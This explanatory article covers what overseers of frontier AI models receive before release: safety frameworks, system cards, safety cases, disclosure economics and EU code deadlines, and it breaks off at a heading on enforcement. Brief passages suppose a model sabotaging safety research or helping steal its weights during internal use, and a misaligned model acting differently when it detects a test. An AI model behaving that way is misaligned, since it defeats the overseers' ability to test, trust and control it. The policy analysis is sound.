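# What information overseers must receive before a frontier model is deployed

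## Who decides on a release and who tells them what

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The company that trains a model, its developer, usually also decides when outsiders may use it. Overseers are people and bodies outside the team building the model whose role is to check, delay or stop its release. They range from the company's own directors to government agencies, and most of what they know about an unreleased model comes from its developer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence on advanced AI, the public and policymakers have limited knowledge of how companies build, safeguard, test and deploy most advanced models, especially those used only inside the companies.

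### Frontier models and two kinds of deployment

Definitions of a frontier model vary. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) includes any general-purpose system whose performance is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability tests. Lawmakers have preferred to use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, because a company can estimate it before training starts. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 operations and reserves its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" above 10^25 operations. The chairs of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the Act, assumed that the obligations would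 bind only about 5 to 15 companies, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years.

Deployment means making a model available for use. Public deployment is release to outsiders, whether to everyone or to selected customers. Internal deployment is usually defined as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it, a definition that comes from *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025). *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) objects that a model on public sale may also be doing sensitive work inside the company. It defines internal deployment by task instead, and includes any model that does AI research, generates training data, evaluates other models or maintains core infrastructure for its developer. A duty to report internal deployment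 would lapse on the day of public release under the first definition but continue under the second.

Developers can start using a model internally long before launch. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) puts the internal period for OpenAI's GPT-4 at roughly six months. The full period for GPT-5 is unknown, because the public record shows only that METR, an outside evaluator, had three weeks' access before release. Anthropic had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in internal use from 24 February 2026 and announced the model on 7 April, releasing it only to a small set of cybersecurity partners. Models used internally often have access to the company's code, training systems and security controls, and some staff work with versions that lack the usual safety filters. A director who first hears of a model a week before launch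 may therefore learn of it months after employees began relying on it.

### The overseers and their powers

Executives normally make the release decision. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of 12 developers' written safety policies, found that in most cases chief executives keep substantial discretion over whether to go ahead.

The overseers closest to the model are the internal safety group, the employees who test it for dangerous abilities and recommend safeguards. They normally act as advisers and can delay a launch only as far as company policy or the executives allow. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on such teams to narrow their work or sign off early so that a product ships on time. The European code addresses this by treating a company as properly organised if, among other things, at least one executive monitors these risks and has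 no responsibility for research or products.

The board of directors can ordinarily overrule or replace the chief executive, so it has something close to a veto over a release even if the company's safety policy does not mention one. Directors can use that power only if they know a release is coming.

Some boards have a safety committee, a smaller group of directors who review risk evidence for the full board. The board decides what powers to give it, from reading reports to reversing a decision. Only three of the 12 developers in the 2025 assessment had oversight by a board-level risk committee. The name "safety committee" can mislead because companies also use it for groups of staff and for joint bodies with a commercial partner. Members of a staff committee still report to the executives whose plans they are reviewing.

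A regulator is a public authority with legal powers over the developer. Depending on the law, it may demand documents, impose or seek fines, or refuse permission for a release. California's Attorney General, for example, can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. These fines apply after a violation, and developers do not need the state's consent before a release.

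Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and tests leading models before public release. It informs ministers and allied governments and can advise developers, but it cannot veto a release. Under its earlier name, the AI Safety Institute (2024) described itself as "not a regulator" and as a secondary check. It did not aim to certify any system as safe, and it said it was not responsible for developers' release decisions. Outsiders may not know the terms of government testing. The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but had not released the text when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared.

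An external evaluator is an organisation outside the developer, often a non-profit or a specialist firm, that tests a model or checks the developer's claims about risk. It usually works under a contract, and Brundage and colleagues note that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of such work. Evaluators advise, and can apply further pressure only by publishing their findings, where the contract allows it.

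### Content, timing and channel

An overseer's formal powers are worth little without information, and the information can fall short in its content, its timing or its channel.

The content a developer sends may be only a launch date and a sentence saying that tests went well. Charnock and colleagues propose a much fuller list for internal models, covering capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. It includes how long the models work without human steering, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and whether the company has tried to make a model fool the company's monitors. Such detail affects how well an overseer can interpret a result. For example, a low score on a dangerous-capability test is reassuring only if the testers made a serious attempt to draw the capability out.

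Timing means how long before a decision the information arrives, and both the decision and the interval need to be stated. Four weeks' notice of a public release may come months after internal use began, and a report that arrives the evening before a board meeting leaves no time for questions, let alone a second test.

Channel means who sends the information and whether the overseer can check it with anyone else. A board that hears only from the chief executive cannot easily tell whether the account is complete. Brundage and colleagues list other sources an auditor could check: interviews with staff, minutes of governance meetings, approval emails, threads in which employees escalated a concern, system logs, and signed statements by management. Access to the model itself also varies. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send queries and read the outputs. Gray-box access adds some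 internal information, such as the model's written reasoning or samples of internal logs. White-box access covers everything, including the training data and the weights, which are the numbers that make up the trained model.

Even with more access, overseers may not know whether the developer has left something out. Brundage and colleagues call this the completeness problem, the challenge of confirming that every relevant system, training run and governance process has been identified. In January 2026 they judged that audits strong enough to rule out significant deception were not yet feasible. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes California's law as an approach in which companies disclose the evidence behind their safety practices and government bodies verify it. The completeness problem matters for this approach because verification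 needs a source other than the company's own summary.

### Safety frameworks, system cards and safety cases

Much of the information reaches overseers in a few standard documents. A safety framework is a developer's policy for all its frontier models. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes existing frameworks as identifying dangerous capabilities, setting thresholds for them, explaining how the company will measure them and outlining the safeguards that a model above a threshold would need. A framework should also show who decides. An overseer can learn the company's rules from it, but not whether a particular model satisfies them.

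A system card, which some companies call a model card, covers one release. It describes what the model can do, how the developer tested it, what risks it found and which safeguards are in place. Developers usually publish the card at launch, and it is the document that journalists and researchers normally see.

A safety case is an argument that one system is safe enough for a stated use. Buhl and colleagues divide it into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The system is assumed to be unsafe until the case shows otherwise. In their sketch, the objective is to keep the chance of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million per year. The scope covers access through a company-run interface and allows for a year of expected improvement from better prompting and added tools. Once the model improves beyond that allowance, the developer must write a new case. The developer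 drafts the document, a reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and it then goes to whoever decides on the release, such as the board or a regulator.

Suppose a model scores 40% on a test of troubleshooting in a virology laboratory, and the developer's framework requires extra safeguards at 60% (both numbers are invented). The system card would contain the score. In the safety case, the developer would have to justify the 60% threshold, show that the test would have exposed a capable model, and explain why 40% leaves enough margin. This gives an overseer much more to work with, but it is harder to do well. Safety cases are common in aviation and nuclear power, where practitioners mostly consider them effective. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence for this, and that critics think safety cases create false assurance.

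Legislation has produced variants of the safety case and the system card. The Model Report that companies following the European code send to the EU's AI Office partly resembles a safety case. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the report must include a detailed justification for treating the risks as acceptable. California's transparency report is closer to a system card, and a developer may publish it as part of one.

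### Notification, approval and publication

The same document can have very different effects depending on the rule under which an overseer receives it. A notification rule requires the developer to tell a particular overseer that a release is coming, but the developer may then proceed even if the overseer objects or never replies. An approval rule blocks the release until the overseer consents.

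Publication makes information available to everyone, but no one has to read it. SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report before or at deployment, so a developer can comply without giving outsiders time to react. Published reports also contain less detail, because companies withhold information that would help attackers or competitors. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors publish redacted reports and give the full text to boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators. Even so, a public document can reach people a confidential one would not, such as a researcher who tries to repeat a test and gets a different result.

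Approval gives the overseer the most power and requires the most expertise. Buhl and colleagues list the capacity to review safety cases among the things both developers and regulators still need to build. If an agency must approve releases but cannot tell a strong safety case from a weak one, it may approve whatever developers submit.

### An illustrative release

The company and the weeks in the timeline below are invented, and in practice the stages overlap. The timeline assumes a developer with an internal safety group, a board safety committee and an external evaluator, in a country with a government testing institute and a regulator.

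| Point | What happens | What could reach an overseer | What could still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 0: main training ends | The developer has a working model and early test scores | Safety group: early scores, compared with the framework's thresholds | Almost everything, including whether anyone uses the model |
| Week 1: internal use begins | Staff put the model to work on code and research | Board committee and regulator: who has access, what the model may do unsupervised, how the company monitors it | Access, permissions and monitoring |
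| Weeks 2–8: refinement and testing | The developer trains the model further, adds safeguards and gives outsiders test access | Evaluator and testing institute: the model itself. Board committee: their findings, if someone passes them on | Further training, safeguards, the launch date |
| Week 9: near-final version | The safety group completes its assessment and drafts the system card or safety case | Board committee: the full evidence, including dissent | Safeguards, choice of customers, the date; retraining is now expensive |
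| Week 10: release decision | Executives decide whether to launch | Board: the recommendation. Regulator: a notification or a request for approval | Launch, delay, a narrower release or none |
| Week 11: public access | Customers start using the model | Everyone: the system card | New restrictions, or withdrawal if the developer runs the model itself |
| Afterwards | Users find faults and the developer issues updates | All overseers: incident reports and revised assessments | Repairs, and the rules for the next model |

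Several proposals would move the first formal report to week 1. Delaney and colleagues want developers to write a risk report arguing that the model is safe to deploy whenever a substantially more capable or riskier model enters internal use. Stix and colleagues recommend giving cleared staff and relevant government agencies a system card before internal deployment, and creating a dedicated internal board to supervise such decisions. One reason to report early is the access the model already has in week 1, which could let it sabotage safety research or help someone steal its own weights before any public launch.

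During weeks 2 to 8, developers can still easily change the product in response to an outside finding. Brundage and colleagues cite pre-release tests in which the British and American government institutes found safety problems that the developers dealt with before launch. But results from testing the week 3 version may no longer hold for the week 9 version, so a board reading them needs to know which version was tested. The European code therefore provides for lighter tests at set points throughout a model's life and a full risk assessment before the model goes on the market.

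After launch, a company that runs a model on its own computers can tighten the safeguards or switch the model off. If the company has published the weights for download, anyone may have copied them, and neither the company nor a regulator can recall the copies.

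## Why developers may stay silent, and what a report is worth

Developers often hold test results that no law requires them to share. Economists have long studied whether people with private information will share it voluntarily, usually using the example of a seller who knows a product's quality. The same reasoning applies to a developer and its overseers, as long as the overseers' opinion has consequences for the developer. A board can withhold approval, a regulator can open an inquiry, and a customer can buy from someone else.

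### Why silence should look like bad news

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a monopolist selling boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may say nothing but may not lie. If the seller promises at least six apples, buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have earned more by promising seven. If the seller says nothing, buyers conclude that the box is empty. The seller can therefore do no better than to state the true number.

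Economists call this process unravelling. Smith illustrates it in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* with students whose grades are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If only those above 3.8 reveal their grades, the best guess about a silent student is 2.9, the midpoint of the remaining range, so everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 gains by revealing theirs. Once they do, the guess falls to 2.45, more students reveal their grades, and the process continues down to the lowest grade.

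In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached the same result for what he called games of persuasion. One of his examples is a regulated firm facing its regulator. The regulator is extremely sceptical and assumes that anything missing is unfavourable, so the firm discloses everything. This result requires that the regulator can verify what the firm reports and can tell when the firm is withholding something. Milgrom acknowledged that this is a strong assumption, since it means the decision-maker can in effect check the statement "I have reported everything I know." Overseers of frontier models usually cannot check that statement. Auditors face the same completeness problem.

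In practice, many developers stay silent. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), only 4 of 13 companies evaluated risks before release and reported the results at release, although companies often publish capability scores. The index suggests that fear of lawsuits is one reason. The count alone does not show whether the other nine had bad results or never ran the tests.

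### When nobody can tell whether evidence exists

That ambiguity is enough to stop the unravelling. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information that would move their company's share price without affecting its future earnings. One answer is that investors do not know whether a silent manager has any information, and a manager who has none cannot prove it. Managers with bad news can therefore stay silent, because investors cannot distinguish them from managers with no news.

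To apply the argument to an AI developer, let x be the safety quality of its model, from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), with every value equally likely. With probability p, the developer has evidence that reveals x. It wants the overseer's estimate of x to be as high as possible, so it withholds results below some threshold t and reports the rest.

An overseer who hears nothing has to weigh two explanations. The developer may have no evidence, which has probability 1 − p and implies an average quality of 1/2. Or it may be hiding a result below t, which has probability pt and implies an average quality of t/2. The overseer's estimate after silence is the weighted average:

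estimate = [(1 − p) × 1/2 + pt × t/2] / [(1 − p) + pt]

A developer whose result is exactly t gets the same estimate whether it reports or not, so this expression must equal t. Multiplying out gives

pt² + 2(1 − p)t − (1 − p) = 0

and the positive solution is

t = (√(1 − p) − (1 − p)) / p

Smith proves that any continuous distribution of quality has exactly one such threshold, which lies below the average. The table shows what follows when the distribution is uniform.

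| Chance that the developer holds evidence (p) | It hides results below (t) | Share of all developers that are silent | Share of all developers hiding a result | Share of silent developers hiding a result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% | 21% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 32% | 22% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 9% | 90% |

If half of developers have a result, one with a result of 0.35 gains by staying silent, because the overseer will assume 0.41. If nine in ten have a result, the same developer would rather report. However, the share of developers hiding a result barely changes (21% and 22%), because fewer results are bad enough to hide but more developers have one. The hidden results are also the worst ones, which overseers most need to see.

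Reporting can also harm the developer, for example by helping competitors. Suppose the harm is equivalent to losing 0.1 of estimated quality. The developer then stays silent if its evidence shows quality below 0.2, even when everyone knows it has evidence. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) gives an equation that combines this harm with Dye's uncertainty. For p = 0.9, adding the harm raises the threshold from 0.24 to 0.35. Confidential reporting could reduce the harm, but it would not remove the uncertainty about whether evidence exists.

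### Why a duty to test and a duty to report need each other

If developers must report whatever they know, they may choose to know less. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) model this problem for firms in general in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*. When disclosure is voluntary, a firm that tests its product can advertise a good result and withhold a bad one. Under a duty to report, it must publish both, so it gains less from testing and fewer firms test. In their model, either rule can be better for society, depending on how much testing the duty discourages. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, had concluded from an earlier model that voluntary disclosure leads to too much information-gathering and that sellers should have to disclose.

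Polinsky and Shavell note that mandatory disclosure would clearly be desirable if the government could also regulate testing, because firms could not then respond by testing less. But regulators rarely know enough to specify every useful test. American rules, for example, require bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one. A developer could likewise pass every required test without ever examining a danger the regulator had not thought of.

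A duty to test is also not enough on its own. It raises p and makes silence more suspicious, but as the table shows, a developer can still gain by hiding its worst results unless evidence is certain to exist. A duty to report forbids this, and is easier to enforce when the overseer knows which tests took place. Even a bare list of completed tests would help, since the overseer could ask for a missing result and assume the worst if none arrived.

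Penalties for withholding information also need careful design. *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure* (Dye, 2015) models a seller who must compensate buyers if an investigator later finds that the seller withheld information. Over a wide range of cases in the model, larger damages lead to less disclosure. Buyers who expect compensation will pay more for an asset about which the seller has said nothing, which makes silence more attractive. This effect depends on the money going to the buyers, so a fine paid to the state should not have the same effect.

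### What a report is worth before and after release

A report has value when it can change a decision. In the following example, which uses invented numbers in arbitrary units, a model is dangerous with probability 0.1. Releasing a safe model gains 10, releasing a dangerous one loses 100, and holding the model back gives 0. The decision-maker counts all the gains and losses.

With no report, releasing the model has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, so the best choice is to hold it. If a perfect report arrives before release, the decision-maker releases the model only when it is safe, for an expected value of 0.9 × 10 = 9.

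If the same report arrives after release, it can still prompt a withdrawal. Suppose withdrawal halves the loss from a dangerous model to 50. Releasing the model and withdrawing it if necessary then gives 9 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which is better than holding but less than half the value of the early report.

| Information | Best choice | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| No report | Hold | 0 |
| Perfect report before release | Release only if safe | 9 |
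| Perfect report after release, when withdrawal halves the loss | Release, then withdraw if dangerous | 4 |
| Perfect report after release, when nothing can be undone | Hold | 0 |

The last row describes a model with downloadable weights. Nobody can take the weights back once they are released, so a late report prevents none of the loss. Releasing would again be worth −1, so the decision-maker holds the model back and the report is worth nothing. A report timed for the public launch also comes too late if the harm occurs earlier, during internal use.

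A report's value depends on its accuracy as well as its timing. An early report based on tests that catch half of dangerous models, with no false alarms, is also worth 4. If the tests catch fewer than one in ten, the report is worth nothing, because the decision-maker should hold the model even after a clean result.

Waiting for a report also means losing some of the benefit of a safe model. In this example, waiting is still better than relying on a late report unless the delay destroys more than about 5.6 of the 10 units of benefit. That could happen in a close commercial race, or if the model had urgent medical uses. For most launches, a few weeks' delay seems unlikely to destroy that much.

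The developer may value the test much less than society does. If it would bear only a fifth of the harm, it expects 9 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 from releasing the model untested. A perfect test would raise this to 9, so the developer would pay at most 2 for it. For society, the test would turn an expected loss of 1 into a gain of 9, an improvement of 10. A developer can therefore weigh its own gains and losses correctly and still skip a worthwhile test, which is a further reason to make testing a duty.

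### The case against wide disclosure

Detailed reports can give away trade secrets such as training methods, unreleased capabilities or launch plans. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), a set of policy principles written for the state, argues that developers lose little by publishing what their competitors already know, and that they can give more sensitive material to the government if it keeps that material secure. This is a form of tiered access, in which different readers receive different amounts of detail.

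Some details are dangerous to publish. A full account of a biological-weapons test, for example, might show which questions defeated the safeguards. The usual answer is to publish the general risk and send the specific weakness first to those who can fix it, as computer-security researchers do. This works less well when no one yet knows how to fix the problem, so such findings may need to stay confidential for longer.

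Reports can also become evidence in court. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* argues that disclosure combined with independent checks could reduce companies' legal exposure by letting them show that they had followed good practice. But it also predicts that developers with suspect practices will be the most vulnerable to lawsuits, so its argument is least reassuring to the developers with the most reason to stay silent.

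A reporting duty also raises a constitutional objection in the United States, because it compels speech. Courts are more likely to uphold a duty that covers "purely factual and uncontroversial" information and is not unduly burdensome. A test score fits that description more easily than a judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable, although the judgement may be more useful to an overseer.

Opponents also warn that reporting slows innovation. Much of the required information already exists inside the company, so the added paperwork can be modest if governments avoid duplicate requests. Companies may still have to wait for the overseer to read the report, but a fixed deadline for the overseer to respond would at least limit that wait.

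A further objection is overload.

 

Grossman warned that when a law demands every material fact, sellers protect themselves against lawsuits by disclosing so much information, some of it irrelevant, that readers can no longer judge quality from it. Milgrom analysed a buyer who can absorb only a limited number of facts, and found an equilibrium in which the seller presents the most favourable ones. If a developer has 100 results and a board has time for ten, the board should expect the ten most favourable. An overseer can counter this by specifying in advance which results must come first. Theorists disagree about how noise affects the decision to disclose at all. *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (2026) finds conditions under which more noise reduces disclosure, whereas several earlier studies found that noise can encourage disclosure.

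Confidential reporting addresses many of these objections, but its value depends heavily on the recipient. An agency may lack the staff to read what it receives, and outsiders cannot check whether it acted. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* favours public disclosure in many cases because journalists, academics and other citizens are often the first to notice harm. Brundage and colleagues propose redacted reports for the public and full ones for boards and some regulators, which would allow both public and confidential disclosure.

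### What the models leave out

The simple models treat p as fixed, but developers decide which tests to run and how thoroughly. In *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* (2022), the informed party chooses what evidence to gather, and finer evidence costs more. The informed party would like to commit to gathering none, but if it can gather evidence secretly and cheaply, it can't resist doing so, and the other side benefits. A developer that needs test results to improve its product may be in a similar position, but it has less reason to investigate dangers that do not affect sales.

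The models also assume that nobody lies. Tobacco companies funded public statements in 1954 that stressed uncertainty about smoking, while research they funded privately reinforced its link with disease. An overseer facing such conduct needs independent checks, because a report that looks complete may be false.

Companies sometimes disclose more than the models predict. Smith points out that managers often disclose bad news, perhaps to build a reputation for candour or to avoid lawsuits. Bertomeu and colleagues found many negative surprises in managers' earnings forecasts, and attribute them to disclosure costs that vary between firms and that investors cannot see. A developer that expects to face the same regulator every few months may also value its credibility more than one favourable decision.

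A developer's safety staff may also have a result that the chief executive has not seen, or that the chief executive has seen but the board has not. Directors may then not know whether a worrying result exists, so Dye's reasoning applies inside the company too. Direct access to safety staff and protection for whistleblowers reduce that uncertainty without relying on the executives' account.

Finally, an AI model may behave differently when it detects a test. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) models testing as a game between an evaluator and a possibly misaligned AI, which gains if it passes the test and then takes its preferred action in deployment. A well-designed test prevents the AI from distinguishing testing from deployment. If the AI can distinguish them, an honest developer can report everything it knows, on time and to the right people, and still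 mislead them.

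## What the European Union, China and South Korea require before release

The European Union's AI Act requires testing of the most capable models but leaves most pre-release reporting to a voluntary code of practice. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, receives several documents under the Act and the code, but developers do not need its approval to launch a model. China's rules for public chatbots are much closer to a licensing system. South Korea requires developers of very large models to report their safety work to a ministry, but they do not need the ministry's consent to release a model.

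### Notice of a large training run

The first document a developer sends in the EU is a short notice. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 52*, a developer must notify the Commission without delay when a model meets the Act's compute threshold of 10^25 training operations, and at the latest two weeks after the model meets the threshold or the developer learns that it will. The notice must show that the model meets the threshold, but it need not include test results, a description of the dangers or a launch date.

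The two weeks for giving notice start once a company knows its model will pass 10^25 operations, so the notice can fall due before training ends, earlier than any other document in the EU process. The Act's explanatory text, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, justifies this on the grounds that training such a model takes considerable planning and developers allocate the computing power in advance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company reserves 10,000 chips for 90 days and each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. Together the chips pass 10^25 operations after about 29 days and reach 3.1 × 10^25 by the end. The company could have calculated this on the day it reserved the chips, so its two weeks may run out before training begins.

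A model that meets the threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk, the Act's term for the risk of large-scale harm such as help with biological weapons, major cyberattacks or loss of human control. A developer can contest this presumption by sending arguments with its notice. If the Commission accepts them, the extra duties end when it informs the developer, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines for these models. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold, so a developer cannot delay them with a weak objection.

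The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold or that nobody has told it about. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts that advises it. The developer of a designated model may ask for a reassessment after six months, but only if it has new reasons.

### What the Act itself requires

Under *Article 53*, developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation that covers training, testing and evaluation results. They have to give it to the AI Office or national authorities only on request. They must also supply information to companies that build products on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of free and open-source models need not keep the technical documentation or supply information to those companies, unless the model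 poses systemic risk.

Signatories to the code of practice must complete a standard documentation form before the model goes on the European market and keep the form for at least ten years, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). This is a weak form of notice because the form stays with the developer until someone asks for it, but an overseer who wants evaluation results at least knows that some record should exist.

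Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk, according to the consolidated text in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*. The developer must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, sale or use. It must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay and protect the model and the computers that run it against cyberattack.

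Neither article requires a developer to send its risk assessment to the AI Office before release. The only reports Article 55 requires developers to submit without being asked are about incidents that have already happened. The code of practice calls for the pre-release report.

### The safety framework and the Model Report

Independent experts wrote the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, applies to developers of models with systemic risk and calls for two main documents from them.

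The first is a safety framework covering all of a company's models. It must define measurable risk tiers, describe the safeguards that each tier requires and state who is responsible for them. For each risk, the company must also estimate when it will build a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have already reached. A regulator can use these forecasts to prepare for a dangerous capability before the company builds a model that has it. The framework must also explain whether governments or other outsiders influence the company's decision to proceed.

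The second document, the Model Report, covers a particular model. Its required contents are much more detailed than the Act's own text:

| Part of the report | What the developer must include |
|---|---|
| Model description | Architecture, capabilities, training method and data; past and expected uses, including work on other AI models; the versions in use or on sale; the principles the model should follow and its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives) |
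| Reasons for proceeding | A detailed justification for accepting the risks, with safety margins; the conditions under which that justification would fail; how the company made its decision and whether outsiders influenced it |
| Risks and evaluations | Risk estimates; all evaluation results relevant to the risks; how testers ran and scored each test and drew out the model's abilities; comparisons with human performance where applicable; at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation |
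| Safeguards | Every safety measure and its limitations; security measures and the attackers they should stop; plans for developing the model over the next six months |
| External reports | Available reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers; why the company chose its evaluators, or why it used none |
| Changes in the risk picture | Developments that affect how companies should manage risk, such as a more efficient training technique or a model whose written reasoning has become harder for people to follow |

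Several of these items address weaknesses in what overseers usually receive. Random samples make it harder for a company to show only its most flattering transcripts, and the AI Office can request more samples. The company must also describe the access and resources its testers had, which helps a reader interpret a low score. Outside evaluators may instead send that description directly to the AI Office, which gives the Office a second, though narrow, source of information.

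The requirement to include "all results" covers only evaluations relevant to understanding the systemic risks, and the developer first judges which ones are relevant. An AI Office official, like an auditor, therefore cannot tell from the report alone whether relevant results are missing.

Samwald and colleagues also let smaller companies give less detail. Any company may cover several models in one report if readers could not understand the safety work on one model without information about the others.

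### Deadlines and permitted delays

The main deadlines, including the one in the Act, are as follows.

| Document | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that a model meets the compute threshold | Commission | Within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will |
| Safety framework | AI Office | Within five business days of the company's final internal approval, which must come no later than four weeks after the notice and two weeks before market release |
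| Model Report | AI Office | By the time the model goes on the market |
| Delayed Model Report | AI Office | Up to 15 business days later, if the Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and receives an interim report without delay |
| Updated framework or Model Report | AI Office | Within five business days of final internal approval; for a Model Report update, the same 15-day extension is possible |
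| First report of a serious incident | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Within 2 to 15 days of learning of the model's involvement, depending on the harm |

A company can wait until about a week before release to send its first framework. It can send the Model Report on launch day, because the code sets no minimum period for the AI Office to read it.

The permitted delay weakens the report further. An interim report need only give the company's reasons for proceeding and explain how the risks have changed. The company can send the evaluation results, the description of safeguards and the outside evaluators' reports three weeks later, when customers may already be using the model. Until then, the AI Office lacks most of the evidence for the company's conclusion.

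Under the code, a company must update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the risks no longer holds, for example after a serious incident or a large gain in capability. If the reason is a change the company itself plans to make to the model, it must finish the new assessment and report before releasing the changed version. Otherwise, it must only update the report within a reasonable time.

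The company must also update the report for its most capable models on the market at least every six months. Samwald and colleagues allow exceptions if the model has not changed, if a more capable one will replace it on the market in less than a month, or if it counts as similarly safe to a reference model that has already gone through the process. Six months is a long time at the current pace of development, so the rule requiring an update after significant changes matters more than the six-month deadline.

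Incident reports have firmer deadlines. A company has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. It must then send further reports at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. These reports come too late for the original release decision, but they can affect whether the model stays on the market or the next one is released.

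### What companies may redact, and from whom

The AI Office receives the full safety framework and the full Model Report, although the company may redact the report where national security laws that bind it require this. The company cannot redact the Office's copy to protect commercial secrets, but the Act requires the Office to keep the information confidential.

The public gets much less information than the regulator. The code requires companies to publish summaries of both documents only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Companies may remove details that would weaken a safeguard or reveal sensitive commercial information. The code adopts the tiered access that many people recommend for dangerous findings, but outsiders can do little to check the quality of the regulator's copy.

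Outside evaluators can partly fill that gap. Under the code, evaluators whose reports appear in the Model Report keep control over publication, subject to existing confidentiality agreements. After launch, companies must give enough independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe. If those evaluators follow the responsible disclosure rules, a company can normally hold back their findings for no more than 30 business days.

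### Release without approval

The company decides whether its model's risks are acceptable. Under the EU's Code of Practice (Samwald et al.), signatories commit to go ahead with a model only if they find that its risks meet the criteria in their own framework, and to restrict, withhold or recall it if necessary. They do not need the AI Office to agree with that finding. A company that wants to delay its Model Report does need the AI Office to judge that it is acting in good faith, but that judgement concerns the paperwork and not the safety of the model.

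The code sets the same launch-day deadline for models with downloadable weights, even though no one can recall those after release.

The Act leaves a larger gap around internal use before launch. Its duties depend mainly on "placing on the market", which the European Commission defines as first making a model available in the EU. This definition includes internal uses that are essential to a product or service for others or that affect people's rights in the EU. A company that uses a new model only to speed up its own research could argue that neither condition applies.

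The code goes somewhat further, because signatories promise to assess risks throughout development and to stop development or use if the risks become unacceptable. However, they choose what triggers the code's lighter tests, such as a certain amount of training or wider access, and do not have to send the AI Office the results each time. The Model Report must later describe how the company has used the model, including to develop or oversee other models, so the AI Office may first read about months of internal use on the day of public release.

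Informal contact may bring information sooner. The AI Office has held technical discussions with developers since August 2025. In *The Commission's enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the European Commission describes these "compliance dialogues" as its preferred first tool. Outsiders do not know how early in a model's life the dialogues usually take place.

### Signatories and everyone else

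*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 companies as full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show in other ways that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright. Meta and the leading Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, are not on the list. Signatories may withdraw at any time.

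Signing the code makes the Commission's demands more predictable, because the Commission concentrates on whether signatories follow it. However, the Commission does not treat adherence as conclusive proof that they comply with the Act.

Companies that do not sign the code must still meet every duty in the Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on signing the code says they must report their measures to the AI Office and show how these satisfy the law. It suggests a gap analysis, which compares a company's own measures with those in the code. Non-signatories may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the Office knows less about how they work. The code's fixed deadline for a Model Report does not apply to them.

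Developers that put a model on the European market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Since most companies replace their leading models within a year or so, the later deadline will probably matter most for models with downloadable weights, which people can keep using for years.

### Enforcement since August 2026

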